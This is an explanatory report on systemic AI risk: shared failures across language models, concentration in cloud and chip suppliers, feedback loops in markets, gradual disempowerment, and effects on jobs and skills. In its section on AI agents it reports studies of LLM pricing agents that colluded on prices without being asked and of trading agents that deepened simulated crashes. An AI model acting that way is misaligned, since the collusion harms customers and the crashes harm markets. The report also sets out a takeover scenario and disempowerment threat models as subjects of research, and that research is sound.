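The result would be nine with no correlation and one with perfect correlation. Adding more models of the same kind would never raise it above 1 ÷ 0.391, or about 2.6. A majority vote of the nine was right 72.0% of the time, compared with 71.8% for the best single model. Nine independent models would have reached about 94%. One reason for caution is that Kohli deliberately included many items on which people disagree, and counted a model as wrong if it differed from the majority of 100 human annotators.

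For the ten hospitals, the relevant number is how often all the models fail together. Chen (2026), in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, measured this for 67 models from 21 providers, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8. On 330 mathematics problems, all the models failed on the same 17, or 5.2%. Chen calculated that the correlations between pairs of models would predict a little over 2%. The 5.2% figure is rough because it is based on only 17 problems (the 95% interval runs from 3% to 8%), and a few mistakes in the answer key would change it noticeably.

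Chen proves that correlations between pairs of models cannot show how often all the models fail together. For example, three models, A, B and C, can each be wrong half the time, with no correlation between any two. If C is wrong exactly when A and B are both right or both wrong, all three fail together a quarter of the time. But if C is wrong exactly when only one of A and B is wrong, all three never fail together, even though the correlations between pairs are the same.

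Even when at least one model answers a question correctly, it can be hard to tell which one. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) tested 15 models on legal questions, and at least one model was right on 98.4% of the questions. But models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. The majority answer was right on 84.3% of questions, compared with 90.5% for the best model alone.

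Choosing models that differ from one another can reduce shared failures a little. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (Tieman and Markou, 2026) compared 38 models by how well their answers to open-ended questions compress together in a file, a rough measure of how similarly they produce text. Pairs that differed more on this measure shared somewhat fewer wrong answers on ten other tests. Groups of five models selected this way gave about a tenth fewer wrong answers under majority vote than equally capable groups. Differences in what the answers meant did not predict fewer shared errors after controlling for the compression measure.

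These experiments are strong evidence against multiplying failure rates as if models from different companies failed independently, but they don't establish how often models would fail together in any particular use. None of them measured failures in a working hospital, and test questions are often harder than everyday ones.

### Dependence on a few suppliers

Organisations also depend on the same companies for models, data centres and chips. Finance has some of the best figures on models. In Cambridge Judge Business School's *2026 Global AI in Financial Services Report* (2026), 76% of the financial firms surveyed used models from OpenAI, 57% from Google and 35% from Anthropic. The figures total well over 100%, so many firms use more than one developer and may be able to switch if one fails. According to CMS's *BoE/FCA*, a law firm's summary of a 2024 survey by British financial regulators,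 the three largest model providers accounted for 44% of the model providers that firms reported, and the three largest cloud providers for 73% of the cloud providers.

Many AI products run on the machines of cloud companies, which rent out computing power. *Cloud Market Share Q3* (Haranas, 2026) reports that Amazon had 26% of the world cloud market in the third quarter of 2026, Microsoft 19% and Google 16%, for a combined 61%. Synergy Research Group's *Cloud Market Share Trends* (2025) gives combined shares of 61%, 62% and 63% for the same quarter of the three previous years, so the market is concentrated but has not become more so. Ownership of AI chips, however, has become more concentrated. The research group Epoch AI estimates that five companies (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) held 71% of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024.

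Nvidia has over 80% of the market for AI chips, according to the bank MUFG's newsletter *The AI Weekly* (2026). Some companies depend on Nvidia less than others. Epoch AI finds that Google has the most AI computing power of any company, mainly because of chips it designs itself. But Google and Nvidia both rely on the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC, which had a record 72.5% of the contract chipmaking market in the second quarter of 2026, according to Focus Taiwan. Tom's Hardware reports that no other contract manufacturer makes competitive volumes of the most advanced chips.

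These dependencies differ in how quickly a failure causes harm. If TSMC's factories stopped, the hospitals' AI systems would keep running on existing chips, and companies would feel the shortage over months as they struggled to expand or replace equipment. If a cloud provider stops, its customers can lose their systems within minutes.

### Two outages

A supplier with a small market share can still cause widespread damage. On 19 July 2024, the cybersecurity company CrowdStrike sent out a faulty software update that crashed Windows machines around the world. Microsoft estimated that 8.5 million machines were affected, less than 1% of all Windows machines, but many of them belonged to airlines, banks and hospitals. Delta Air Lines alone cancelled about 7,000 flights over five days. Parametrix, which insures against outages, estimated that the 500 largest US companies, excluding Microsoft, lost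 $5.4 billion.

CrowdStrike's own analysis traced the failure to a small error, in which the update made the software look for a 21st input value when it had received only 20. The company withdrew the update after 78 minutes, but many machines could no longer start normally and staff had to repair them one by one. About 99% of the affected software was running again ten days later.

Researchers at the University of California San Diego later found signs of disruption at 759 of the 2,232 US hospitals they could observe, including in patient care systems. They looked at the hospitals' networks from outside and could not confirm that CrowdStrike had caused each disruption, and the company rejected the study. If even half of the cases were due to the update, one supplier's mistake disrupted several hundred hospitals on the same day.

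An outage at Cloudflare on 18 November 2025 kept many people from reaching the websites of ChatGPT and Claude. Competing companies run the two services, and neither model had broken, but both sites relied on Cloudflare, which filters and speeds up traffic for a large part of the web. According to Cloudflare, a database change doubled the size of a file it uses to detect bots. The file exceeded a limit in the software that handles traffic, and the software crashed. Most traffic was flowing again after about three hours.

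A hospital that used ChatGPT's website and kept Claude's as a backup could have lost access to both that morning. Its risk register might well have listed OpenAI and Anthropic as separate suppliers but omitted Cloudflare, with which the hospital had no contract.

### When a shared supplier is safer

One advantage of concentration is that a large supplier can afford better engineers, more testing and round-the-clock security staff. Ten small suppliers may each be so much worse that their independence isn't worth having. Whether this is true for the ten hospitals depends on how much more reliable the shared system is and how the harm adds up across them.

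Suppose the shared system has a 0.5% yearly chance of failure, half that of each separate system. If harm rises in proportion to the number of hospitals affected, sharing halves the expected harm. If harm rises with the square of that number, as in the earlier calculation, the shared system causes an expected 0.005 × 100 = 0.5 units of harm a year, against 0.11 for the separate systems. Switching then halves each hospital's own risk but more than quadruples the expected harm to the region. To break even, the shared system would have to fail about one-ninth as often as each separate one.

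That requirement is weaker if the separate systems are not fully independent, which the experiments on language models suggest is common. With the one in 1,000 chance of a common flaw from the earlier example, ten separate systems cause about 0.2 units of expected harm a year, and a shared system needs to be only about five times as reliable. The case for sharing is also stronger if hospitals can work well without AI for a day, because the harm from a joint failure is then closer to the sum of ten small failures.

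Organisations that share a supplier can recover faster when the supplier can fix the fault centrally. Cloudflare restored service by correcting its own file, without its customers having to do anything, whereas CrowdStrike's customers had to repair their own machines. Most hospitals would use a large AI model over the internet, so its developer could restore the previous version for all of them at once. However, a shared supplier is also a more valuable target for attackers. *Financial Stability Board Sounds the Alarm Over Frontier AI Risks* (Muncaster, 2026) reports that the Board raised the issue of supplier concentration in a warning about AI and cyberattacks.

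Quick repair also requires someone to notice the fault. An outage is obvious within minutes, but a model that consistently underrates one kind of chest pain keeps running, and if every hospital uses it, no hospital's results look unusual next to the others'. Checking it with a second model may not be enough. When Kim and colleagues used one language model to mark the answers of others, the marking model overstated the accuracy of weaker models because it marked their wrong answers as correct whenever it had made the same mistake.

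## Harm from interaction and from gradual change

The outages and shared errors in the previous section began with a fault in a system. Large harm can also arise when every system works as its owner intended. Firms and people may react to one another in ways that turn a small problem into a big one, or many small changes may add up until a society can no longer cope with an ordinary shock.

### Risk that comes from inside the system

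On 10 June 2000, thousands of people walked onto London's new Millennium Bridge, and within moments it swayed so violently that some of them clung to the rails. The swaying came from the small sideways push that each person gives with every step, not from their weight, which the bridge could easily carry. In a crowd walking at random, the pushes to the left and right roughly cancel out. But when a gust of wind moved the bridge slightly, everyone adjusted their stance at the same moment to keep their balance. This pushed the bridge further, and everyone had to adjust again.

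*Endogenous Risk* (Danielsson and Shin, 2002) uses the Millennium Bridge in London to introduce endogenous risk, the risk from shocks "generated and amplified within the system". The chance of a thousand people walking in step would be almost zero if their steps were independent, but it is close to one when the bridge moves under their feet. Tests after the bridge closed found that the wobble grew only slightly until 156 people were on the bridge, then rose sharply when ten more joined.

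Endogenous risk requires that people react to their environment and that their reactions change it. Financial markets meet both conditions. Suppose an investment fund buys 100 in shares with 90 of borrowed money and 10 of its own money, called equity. Its rules limit leverage, the ratio of assets to equity, to 10. If share prices then fall by 2%, the shares are worth 98 and the debt is still 90, so equity shrinks to 8. The fund may now hold only 80 in shares, so it sells 18 to repay debt.

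If one small fund does this, it becomes safer and hardly anyone notices. But suppose all funds follow the same rule and sell at once, pushing prices down by another 1%. Suppose also that smaller sales lower prices proportionally less.

| Round | Price fall | Each fund's equity | Shares each fund must sell |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (outside shock) | 2% | 8.0 | 18.0 |
| 2 | 1% | 7.2 | 7.2 |
| 3 | 0.4% | 6.9 | 2.6 |
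| 4 | 0.14% | 6.8 | 0.9 |

The selling stops after prices have fallen by about 3.6% in total, nearly twice the original shock. If the same sales moved prices twice as much, the total fall would be about 7.4%. But if investors without debts buy as soon as shares look cheap, there may be no second round.

None of these funds has made a mistake or broken a rule, and the rule that protects each fund also forces it to sell. The British regulator faced a similar problem in 2002. Life insurers had to show they would stay solvent if the market fell a further 25%, and the regulator relaxed this test to prevent forced sales of shares.

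The share of the market that follows such a rule can be small. Before the crash of October 1987, about $100 billion, or 3% of the US stock market's value, was in formal programmes that sold shares as prices fell. Under these programmes, managers should have sold about $12 billion of shares by the end of the Friday before the crash, but they had sold only $4 billion. Much of the rest was still unsold when the market opened on Monday. The 3% is probably too low, because many other investors followed similar rules informally.

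A stress test of one fund would miss the later rounds if it assumed that prices fell by 2% and then stayed there. Danielsson and Shin compare this to treating poker as roulette, where the players' bets don't affect the outcome. They accept the roulette view when traders have diverse opinions and positions, because one trader's sale is then often another's purchase. This is another reason to worry about many firms using the same AI model, even if the model makes no errors.

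### AI agents in the same market

An AI agent is a system that pursues a goal over many steps with little supervision, for example by watching share prices and placing orders. According to *Trading Agents or Market Crashers?* (Wang and Saxena, 2026), the broker Robinhood reported more than 150,000 accounts for AI-agent trading by September 2026.

*Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond, Chan and colleagues, 2025) sorts the failures of such agents into three types, according to their goals and whether people want them to cooperate. In miscoordination, agents with the same goal fail to work together, as when two self-driving cars try to avoid a collision but swerve to the same side. In conflict, agents with different goals fail to cooperate. The leveraged funds arguably belong here, since they would all lose less if they sold more slowly, but a fund that waits alone gains nothing. Collusion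 is unwanted cooperation, such as sellers keeping prices high at their customers' expense.

Hammond and colleagues also list seven risk factors that can lead to these failures: information that only some agents have, network effects, selection pressures, destabilising dynamics, difficulty in making credible commitments, goals or abilities that emerge only in a group, and security weaknesses. Destabilising dynamics come closest to endogenous risk. In 2011, two simple pricing programs on Amazon kept reacting to each other until both were offering a biology textbook for about $24 million. In the flash crash of 6 May 2010, US shares lost roughly $1 trillion in 15 minutes. Later studies concluded that high-speed trading algorithms contributed to the crash but did not cause it. Such algorithms act so much faster than the people overseeing them that those people have little time to step in.

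*Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models* (Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer, 2024) tested whether language models would keep prices high without being asked. In each round, two agents set prices for two competing firms, one agent per firm, and then saw both prices and their own firm's sales. Their instructions were to maximise long-term profit and did not mention collusion or price wars. The agents could not exchange messages, and nobody told them that their competitor was a computer.

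The agents quickly and consistently arrived at prices above the competitive level. The competitive level is the price at which neither firm could earn more in a single round by changing its own price. Small changes in the agents' instructions affected prices and profits. When the instructions repeated that long-term profit was the goal, the two firms' profits came close to those of a monopolist. When the instructions mentioned that a lower price could increase sales, prices were lower but still above the competitive level.

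To find out why, Fish and colleagues reset the simulation to an earlier point and replaced an agent's written reasoning with a passage from another run about avoiding price wars. Prices then rose substantially. The agents' behaviour also fitted a pattern of reward and punishment, in which an agent responds to a low price by keeping its own prices low for several rounds. A 2026 revision of the paper reported that the results held for a newer model, GPT-5.2.

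Collusion is more likely in an experiment with only two sellers. *Who Leads and Who Collects* (2026) points out that both theory and laboratory experiments find collusion harder to sustain with more firms. But there is also evidence from real markets. Many German petrol stations adopted pricing software in 2017. Where two stations competed locally, margins rose after both had adopted it (by 28%, according to Hammond and colleagues), but not when only one had. A trial of the software at one station would therefore have missed this increase. Higher petrol prices in some towns are too small a harm to count as a systemic risk, but the same effect across much of the economy would be large.

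Wang and Saxena measured how three language models trade, then had hundreds of agents that decide the same way trade in a simulated market. They started with a 9.2% fall in prices, about the size of the 2010 crash. When 400 agents used a model that sells as prices drop, the fall deepened to 17.3%, even though no one attacked or deceived the agents. Fixed loss limits outside the model removed the effect.

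Other experiments are more reassuring. *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability, From Model Risk to Systemic Risk* (2026) describes a study in which Hansen and Lee repeated a classic experiment on herding, or following the crowd, with language models instead of financial professionals. The models relied on their private information 61–97% of the time, compared with 46–51% for the professionals. In the simulated market of *Why Better Models Can Create Riskier Systems* (2026), identical AI traders with accurate information moved prices closer to the asset's true value.

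These results do not rule out a deeper crash. The leveraged funds sold together because they followed the same rule and saw the same prices, not because they copied each other. AI traders may likewise respond identically to a piece of news without following the crowd. *AI Agent Observability in Finance* (2026), a survey of research on trading agents, cites evidence that models copy analysts' ratings when these appear in their instructions or data. If thousands of agents receive the same wrong rating, their independence from each other does not help much. But the survey found no study that had applied market-wide measures of herding to live trading by AI agents, so the size of the problem outside simulations remains unclear.

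Hammond and colleagues complain that developers build and test AI systems in isolation. A developer could test for some interaction effects by running Fish and colleagues' experiment with two copies of its own model. Reproducing the mix of agents in a real market would be harder, because that mix changes as customers and competitors adopt new models. Even knowing the mix might not be enough to predict the outcome. In *Machine Spirits* (2026), six agents traded an asset over 50 periods. In markets with different kinds of agents, identical set-ups sometimes led to stable prices and sometimes to repeated bubbles, without any outside shock, so a single stable run would not have told a developer much about the risk.

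### Many small harms and one collapse

Market crashes happen quickly, but other harms could build up over decades. *Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (Kasirzadeh, 2024) distinguishes two routes to an existential catastrophe, meaning human extinction or an unrecoverable decline in humanity's potential. The decisive route is an abrupt, large-scale event. The standard example is a superintelligent system whose goal is to make paperclips and which kills people so that they can't switch it off. On the accumulative route, "smaller, lower-severity disruptions" gradually weaken society until a trigger causes a collapse from which it can't recover.

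Kasirzadeh illustrates this with a scenario set in 2040. By then, AI has made fake news hard to distinguish from real news, weakened the security of household devices, spread mass surveillance and eliminated nearly 40% of the jobs that existed before 2025. Then a cyberattack cuts off power on three continents. Financial markets collapse and people riot. Governments struggle to restore order because much of the public no longer trusts them, and regional conflicts grow into wars. The same attack might have caused a severe but brief crisis in a society with trusted institutions and a stable economy.

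A smaller hypothetical case shows why assessments of single products can miss this build-up. Suppose a region has 100 doctors who can read scans without AI, and needs at least 40 of them to get through a long outage. Nine AI products launch in the same year, and each causes a different seven doctors to lose the skill. Each developer finds that its own product would reduce the number from 100 to 93, which seems harmless. Together the products reduce it to 37, below the 40 needed, and nobody notices the shortfall until the next outage.

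Kasirzadeh answers two objections. One is that civilisations have collapsed before without humanity dying out or losing its future. She replies that the modern world is far more interconnected, as COVID-19 showed when it disrupted economies and supply chains worldwide. The pandemic is good evidence that disruption can spread quickly, but most economies recovered within a few years, so it is weak evidence that disruption can be permanent.

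The other objection is that nobody can track so many small disruptions or predict their combined effect. Kasirzadeh replies that the complexity is realistic, and that it calls for monitoring how harms combine and watching for early warning signs. This is a fair argument for collecting data, but she doesn't say where the critical thresholds lie, and without them it's difficult to tell whether a society is close to collapse or merely has many problems.

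### Gradual disempowerment

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) describes a slow catastrophe that needs no trigger. Shops could stay open and the economy could keep growing while people lose their influence over both. The argument has six premises:

1. The economy, culture and states serve human interests fairly well at present, but nothing guarantees that they will continue to do so.
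2. People keep these systems in line partly through deliberate acts, such as voting, striking and choosing what to buy. The systems also depend on human work and thought. A government needs taxpayers and soldiers, for example, and soldiers can refuse to fire on a crowd.
3. If AI takes over this work, both forms of influence weaken. A strike has little force if the employer does not need the strikers.
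4. Some systems already reward outcomes that are bad for people, such as addictive entertainment, and AI may pursue those rewards more effectively than people do.
5. Trouble in one system spreads to others. A company that grows rich by replacing its workers can spend some of the money on lobbying against rules that would protect them.
6. If several systems drift away from human interests together, people may end up unable to command resources or influence events, and eventually even to feed themselves.

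Kulveit and colleagues distinguish two degrees of this outcome. In relative disempowerment, people may be richer than today, perhaps living on government payments, but they make fewer and fewer important decisions. In absolute disempowerment, they struggle to afford land, energy and food because AI-run businesses can pay more for them.

The argument depends heavily on the claim that states and markets serve people largely because they need them. Kulveit and colleagues support it with rentier states, which live off income such as oil revenue instead of taxes and tend to be less responsive to their citizens. Norway is an obvious counterexample, since it was already an established democracy when it found large oil reserves in 1969 and has remained one. But Norway still needs its citizens' work and taxes, so it isn't evidence of what would happen if a government needed neither. The premise is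 plausible but untested, because no country has been in that position.

The argument also depends on AI replacing most human work, including the kinds of new jobs that earlier technologies tended to create. Kulveit and colleagues expect AI to differ from those technologies because it could compete with people at nearly all mental tasks. If people remain better at a large share of valuable work, employers and governments will still need them, and the gradual change may stop well short of disempowerment.

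### Would people let it happen?

*Why do we need social singularity?* (Jedlička, 2026) argues that Kasirzadeh and Kulveit et al. both describe feedback that worsens harm but neglect feedback that would slow the process. People who lose their jobs or their say in public life tend to organise. English textile workers smashed power looms in 1811–12, and Hollywood writers went on strike in 2023 partly over AI. The workers AI threatens are often skilled professionals, who may be better placed to organise than the textile workers were. The paper also argues that a uniform, worldwide decline is unlikely because countries have different institutions. The European Union, for instance, may cushion job losses better than the United States.

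Kulveit and colleagues anticipate part of this objection. They argue that growing prosperity could keep people from noticing the problem, and that competition would put those who acted at a disadvantage. A country that limits AI to protect its citizens' influence could fall behind one that does not, and a government with automated police and surveillance would have less to fear from protests. Jedlička considers this too pessimistic but concedes that machine-breaking often had only short-lived direct effects. The alternative in Jedlička's paper is not especially comforting either, because it includes serious social conflict over AI, possibly before the most advanced systems arrive.

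The timing of resistance may matter more than whether people resist at all. Workers have the most bargaining power while employers still need them, and voters have the most while governments still depend on their taxes. Early resistance could therefore change the outcome, while the same resistance twenty years later might achieve little. This supports Jedlička's view if the harm is visible early, and that of Kulveit and colleagues if rising incomes hide it.

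Another objection is that people would keep legal and political control. They would still own the companies, elect the governments and write the laws, and each institution could keep the others in check. Kulveit and colleagues reply that people can keep formal control but lose real influence, for example if politicians rely on AI to draft laws and explain them. They also argue that one institution's help can create a new dependence. If the state taxes AI companies and pays everyone an income, that solves the economic problem but leaves citizens dependent on a state that no longer depends on them. As an example of owners losing power, they cite the English landed aristocracy, who held most of the wealth at the start of the industrial revolution but still lost power to entrepreneurs.

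These replies show that legal control could fail, but not that it probably would. Kulveit and colleagues mention the tobacco industry, which spent decades using its money to influence laws and public attitudes. Many governments still eventually restricted smoking, so the example also shows that political systems can correct themselves, even if slowly. However, the argument is about AI taking over the work of voters, officials and police, which tobacco companies never did.

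The drift can continue even if every AI system does what its operator asks. A tax office might test a model on thousands of returns and find it accurate and fair, but it cannot learn from that test whether the government will still need its citizens' work in thirty years. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) notes that a gradual loss of control has no single agent behind it and no single defining event. Much of the risk management would therefore have to happen downstream of the developer, through decisions about where society uses AI and how people who lose their work can still meet their needs.

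## How large the systemic risks are

The best data on systemic risks cover employment, because statistical agencies and payroll companies already count workers every month. Evidence on people's skills comes from a small number of experiments, and evidence on finance comes mainly from simulations and from past crises that AI did not cause. In all three areas, measuring a change is easier than working out how much of it would have happened without AI.

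### Total employment

Bengio and colleagues cite a study estimating that AI could affect around 60% of jobs in advanced economies and 40% in emerging ones. These jobs are "exposed" to general-purpose AI, meaning that it can do some of their tasks or help with them. The figures are a poor guide to how many jobs will disappear, because they include both an accountant who loses her job to AI and one who uses it to finish sooner and take on more clients.

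A November 2026 report by two US research groups, the Burning Glass Institute and RAISE US, estimates that the US has 1.5 million fewer white-collar jobs than it would if earlier growth had continued. As Irwin and Brown (2026) explain in *1m+ missing jobs*, the researchers extended the 2005–19 growth trend to the present. That trend would have produced about 33.4 million white-collar jobs by now, but there are about 31.9 million. White-collar employment has fallen by about 700,000 since April 2023, while the rest of the economy has gained 4.4 million jobs. The researchers attribute the gap to employers not hiring people, rather than to layoffs.

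The 1.5 million shortfall depends heavily on the trend line. If white-collar employment had stayed at its April 2023 level, it would still be about 800,000 below the line, because the line keeps rising. If trend growth had slowed by half a percentage point a year after 2019, perhaps because the working-age population was growing more slowly, the line would now be about 1.1 million lower and the shortfall only about 400,000. The researchers also name two other possible causes, higher interest rates and the end of the pandemic hiring boom. White-collar employment is clearly below its earlier trend, but AI's share of the gap is unknown.

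Other studies find little change in total employment. *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026) uses records from the payroll company ADP that cover between 3.5 and 5 million US employees a month. It finds no evidence of widespread job losses across the economy. Between November 2022, when OpenAI released ChatGPT, and June 2026, employment in the sample grew by about 6% overall and by about 4% in the fifth of occupations most exposed to AI. These figures may overstate growth a little, because the sample includes only firms that existed throughout the period, and these grew faster than national employment did. But the Yale Budget Lab also found no clear sign of an effect on employment in October, according to EconoTimes' *Economists Test AI as Effects on Research Jobs Remain Unclear*.

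Effects are easier to see in freelance work because customers can stop buying it at any time. Bengio and colleagues report that writing jobs on one online platform fell by 2% in the four months after ChatGPT's release, and writers' monthly earnings by 5.2%. In another study, demand for freelance skills that AI can replace, such as translation, fell sharply, while demand for machine-learning programming rose by 24%.

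### Young workers

The clearest change is among people at the start of their careers. In the ADP records, employment of 22–25-year-olds in the two most exposed fifths of occupations fell by about 11% between November 2022 and June 2026. In the other three fifths, it grew by about 10%. Together the two figures give the size of the gap:

1 − 0.89 ÷ 1.10 = 0.19

Young people's employment in exposed occupations is 19% lower than if it had kept pace with less exposed occupations. The gap was 15% in July 2025. Brynjolfsson and colleagues found no comparable gap among experienced workers.

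The 19% gap can partly reflect young people entering different occupations, so it doesn't mean that 19% of their jobs have gone. Suppose each group starts with 100 young workers, and ten people who would have become programmers become nurses instead. The groups now have 90 and 110 workers, a gap of 18%, even though nobody is out of work. In the ADP sample, total employment of 22–25-year-olds was about 2% lower in June 2026 than in November 2022, while employment of workers aged 35–40 had grown by 11%.

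Several details suggest that AI is part of the cause. The declines are concentrated in occupations where people mostly use AI to do tasks for them, and employment is flat or rising where they mostly use it as an aid. The gap remains when the researchers leave out technology firms and computer occupations, and when they allow for remote work and for how sensitive occupations are to interest rates. It also kept widening long after interest rates had peaked.

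However, employment in occupations more and less exposed to AI had already diverged at times before ChatGPT, particularly around the pandemic. The gap is smaller in national surveys than in the ADP records. It also shrinks when the researchers compare occupations that require similar levels of education, which could mean that demand for graduates fell for some other reason. But it could also mean that AI replaces what graduates learn at university, in which case adjusting for education removes part of AI's effect. Brynjolfsson and colleagues present their findings as early warning signs, not as estimates of what AI caused.

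Orr, Tucker and Warren (2026) studied graduates instead of occupations in *Graduating Into Disruption*, a US Census Bureau working paper. They rated each college major's exposure to AI by how many of the tasks in its graduates' typical jobs AI could do, then followed graduates' employment and pay in administrative records. For graduates of the most exposed majors, the chance of having a job soon after graduation fell by five percentage points compared with the years before ChatGPT, and initial earnings fell by 13%.

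Palmer (2026) reports in *AI Created Recession-Like Job Market for Some New Grads* that the loss of earnings is about as large as the loss from graduating into a big recession. About half of it comes from lower pay within the industries these graduates usually enter, and the rest from more of them working in lower-paid sectors such as restaurants and retail. The effect weakens as graduates gain experience, but there are not yet enough years of data to tell whether they fully recover. Accounting, computer science, journalism and engineering are among the most exposed majors.

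Researchers have found similar patterns outside the United States. *Generative AI* (Bergeaud, Bertheau and colleagues, 2026), a study for the Banque de France, finds that permanent hires of young people in France have fallen more in exposed occupations than in others since late 2022. Fewer contracts are ending too, and total employment at firms that use AI intensively does not differ significantly from that at other firms. In South Korea, employment of 15–29-year-olds fell by 285,000 between June 2022 and June 2026, and 268,000 of those jobs were in industries highly exposed to AI, according to Bank of Korea figures cited in *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (Qiao, Zeng and Ó hÉigeartaigh, 2026), a report for the World Internet Conference. The Bank could not separate AI's effect from other changes in hiring. A shrinking population of young Koreans could explain part of the fall, but it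 would not by itself explain why nearly all the losses were in exposed industries.

### Why other studies find almost no effect

Humlum and Vestergaard (2026), in *Still Waters, Rapid Currents*, reach a very different result for Denmark. In late 2024 they surveyed 25,000 workers at 7,000 workplaces in 11 exposed occupations, including accountants, software developers and teachers. They linked the answers to official records of pay and hours, and compared chatbot users with non-users before and after ChatGPT appeared. The average effect on earnings and hours was close to zero, and the data rule out an average effect larger than 2%.

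Most employers in these occupations promoted chatbots in some way, and 85% of users said they spent the time they saved on other tasks. About 17% of users at workplaces that promoted chatbots had taken on entirely new tasks, such as checking AI output. Users were also more likely to have changed occupation. The earnings of those who did grew 12 percentage points faster than those of other employed workers, but there were too few of them to raise the average.

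Employment of young Danes also fell in occupations exposed to AI. However, workplaces that encouraged chatbot use did not cut their hiring of young people any more than other workplaces did, so Humlum and Vestergaard conclude that firms adopting AI did not drive the decline. This is strong evidence against the simplest explanation, that firms buy AI and stop hiring trainees.

Comparing firms that adopt AI with firms that don't gives weaker evidence about the economy as a whole, because one firm's use of AI can affect jobs at another. Suppose two accounting firms have equally many clients and 100 trainees each. One adopts AI, needs 20% fewer trainees per client, and uses its lower costs to win a quarter of its rival's clients. It still employs 100 trainees (100 × 1.25 × 0.8), while the rival now needs only 75. Comparing the two firms would make AI look good for trainees, although 25 of the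 200 trainee jobs have gone. A firm might also stop hiring because it expects to adopt AI next year, as Brynjolfsson and colleagues point out.

The timing of the studies also matters. The Danish records end in December 2024, when most workers used AI as a chatbot that answered questions. AI agents can now carry out much longer tasks without help. The US gap was still widening in June 2026.

*The Early Impacts of AI on Employment among Recent College Graduates* (Fairlie and Wu, 2026) also reports a reassuring result from more recent American data. It examines unemployment in the summer of 2026, when Fairlie and Wu expected any effect of AI to be easiest to detect. The rate among recent graduates did not jump compared with earlier summers, and did not rise significantly relative to older graduates or to young people without a degree. The result was the same when the rate included people who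 wanted a job but did not count as unemployed, which raised it by nearly two percentage points.

This can be reconciled with the Census Bureau paper, because the damage may be severe for some graduates but small for graduates as a whole. Graduates who take restaurant jobs still count as employed. And if a tenth of graduates have the most exposed majors, a five-point fall in their employment lowers the average for all graduates by only half a point, which is hard to detect in a household survey. The share of recent graduates in jobs that don't require a degree has risen slightly over three years but is still lower than it was after the 2008 financial crisis, according to the Economic Policy Institute's *Class of 2026*.

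Employers are more optimistic. The Kentucky Chamber's *New Report Examines How AI Is Reshaping Entry-Level Hiring* (2026) describes a survey of nearly 1,500 executives and senior recruiters. Among those whose organisations had at least explored AI, 46% said they increased entry-level hiring in 2025 and 13% said they reduced it. But these percentages count employers, not jobs. If 46 small firms each hire one more graduate and 13 large firms each hire 20 fewer, they hire 214 fewer graduates in total. Payroll records are better evidence because they count workers and don't depend on what executives remember or want to say.

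The evidence is fairly strong that it has become harder for young people to enter occupations exposed to AI, and moderately strong that AI is one reason. It doesn't show large job losses across the economy up to mid-2026. It is too early to know whether professions will later run short of experienced people, because the affected graduates left college only a few years ago.

### Forecasts of larger effects

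Predictions of AI's economic effects in the coming years differ enormously. Humlum and Vestergaard contrast two from 2025. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, predicted that AI could eliminate half of all entry-level white-collar jobs and push unemployment to 10–20% within one to five years. The economist Daron Acemoglu predicted that AI would raise total factor productivity (output for a given amount of labour and capital) by less than 0.7% over ten years, or less than 0.07 percentage points a year.

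The jobs forecast and the productivity forecast can hardly both be right. If AI took over enough work to raise unemployment from 4% to 10%, and output stayed the same, the remaining workers would each produce nearly 7% more. Even after allowing for the cost of the AI, that is probably several times Acemoglu's figure. Mass unemployment with almost no gain in productivity would require output to fall too, as in an ordinary recession.

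According to Bengio and colleagues, much of the disagreement among economists is about whether AI will eventually do nearly all valuable tasks more cheaply than people. If it does, wages and employment could fall substantially. If people keep an advantage in many tasks, higher productivity may increase demand for the remaining work, as it did after earlier waves of automation. Those waves caused serious hardship for displaced workers, but many workers' real wages later rose strongly.

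The effects may be slower because a company with a capable model still has to connect it to old software, retrain staff, decide who answers for mistakes and change how it organises work. Computers spread through offices long before economists could find their effects in productivity statistics, and Humlum and Vestergaard think AI may be following the same pattern. Their results support this view for 2023 and 2024, when most exposed workplaces had adopted chatbots without any measurable change in hours worked.

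But AI has spread faster than the personal computer or the internet did. The share of US workers using it rose from 30% in December 2024 to 46% by mid-2025, according to Bengio and colleagues. Companies may also need to reorganise less for agents than for earlier software, since they can give an agent the same instructions and files they would give a new employee. The slow pace up to 2024 is therefore weak evidence that it will stay slow. Still, the 10–20% forecast goes far beyond the data so far, and job losses would have to accelerate sharply within a few years to reach it.

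### Skills and judgement

The evidence on human autonomy mostly concerns how relying on AI affects people's abilities. The 6% drop in doctors' ability to find tumours, mentioned earlier, appeared after only three months of working with AI. The effect was larger in an experiment with nearly 1,000 high-school students, described by Qiao and colleagues. Some students practised mathematics with an AI tutor that could give them the answers. They did better in practice, but when they lost access to the tutor, they scored about 17% lower in the exam than students who had never used AI tools.

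The school experiment is better evidence of cause and effect than surveys of people who choose how much to use AI. In one survey of 666 people, heavier users of AI rated their own critical thinking lower. That could mean that AI weakens critical thinking, or that people who dislike hard thinking use AI more. Bengio and colleagues say research on this question is at an early stage.

People can also make worse decisions with AI without having lost any skill, because they accept its mistakes, a tendency called automation bias. In one experiment, 2,784 participants labelled data with the help of AI suggestions, some of which were wrong. They were less likely to correct a wrong suggestion if doing so took extra effort, or if they had a favourable attitude towards AI. In another study, people who wrote with a chatbot's help shifted their opinions towards those the chatbot suggested.

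None of these experiments measured harm to society. The harm from a loss of skill depends on how often AI is wrong or unavailable. In an invented example, 100 patients each have a tumour. A doctor working alone finds 80 of the tumours. An AI system finds 95, and a skilled doctor who checks its work finds three of the remaining five, for a total of 98. A doctor who has come to rely on the system finds only one, for a total of 96. The loss of skill means that two more tumours are missed, but the total is still well above the 80 found without AI. If the system breaks down, the less skilled doctor finds only 75, five fewer than before AI arrived. A widespread loss of skill would therefore do most harm during an outage that affects many users at once, or when a model they share repeatedly makes the same mistake.

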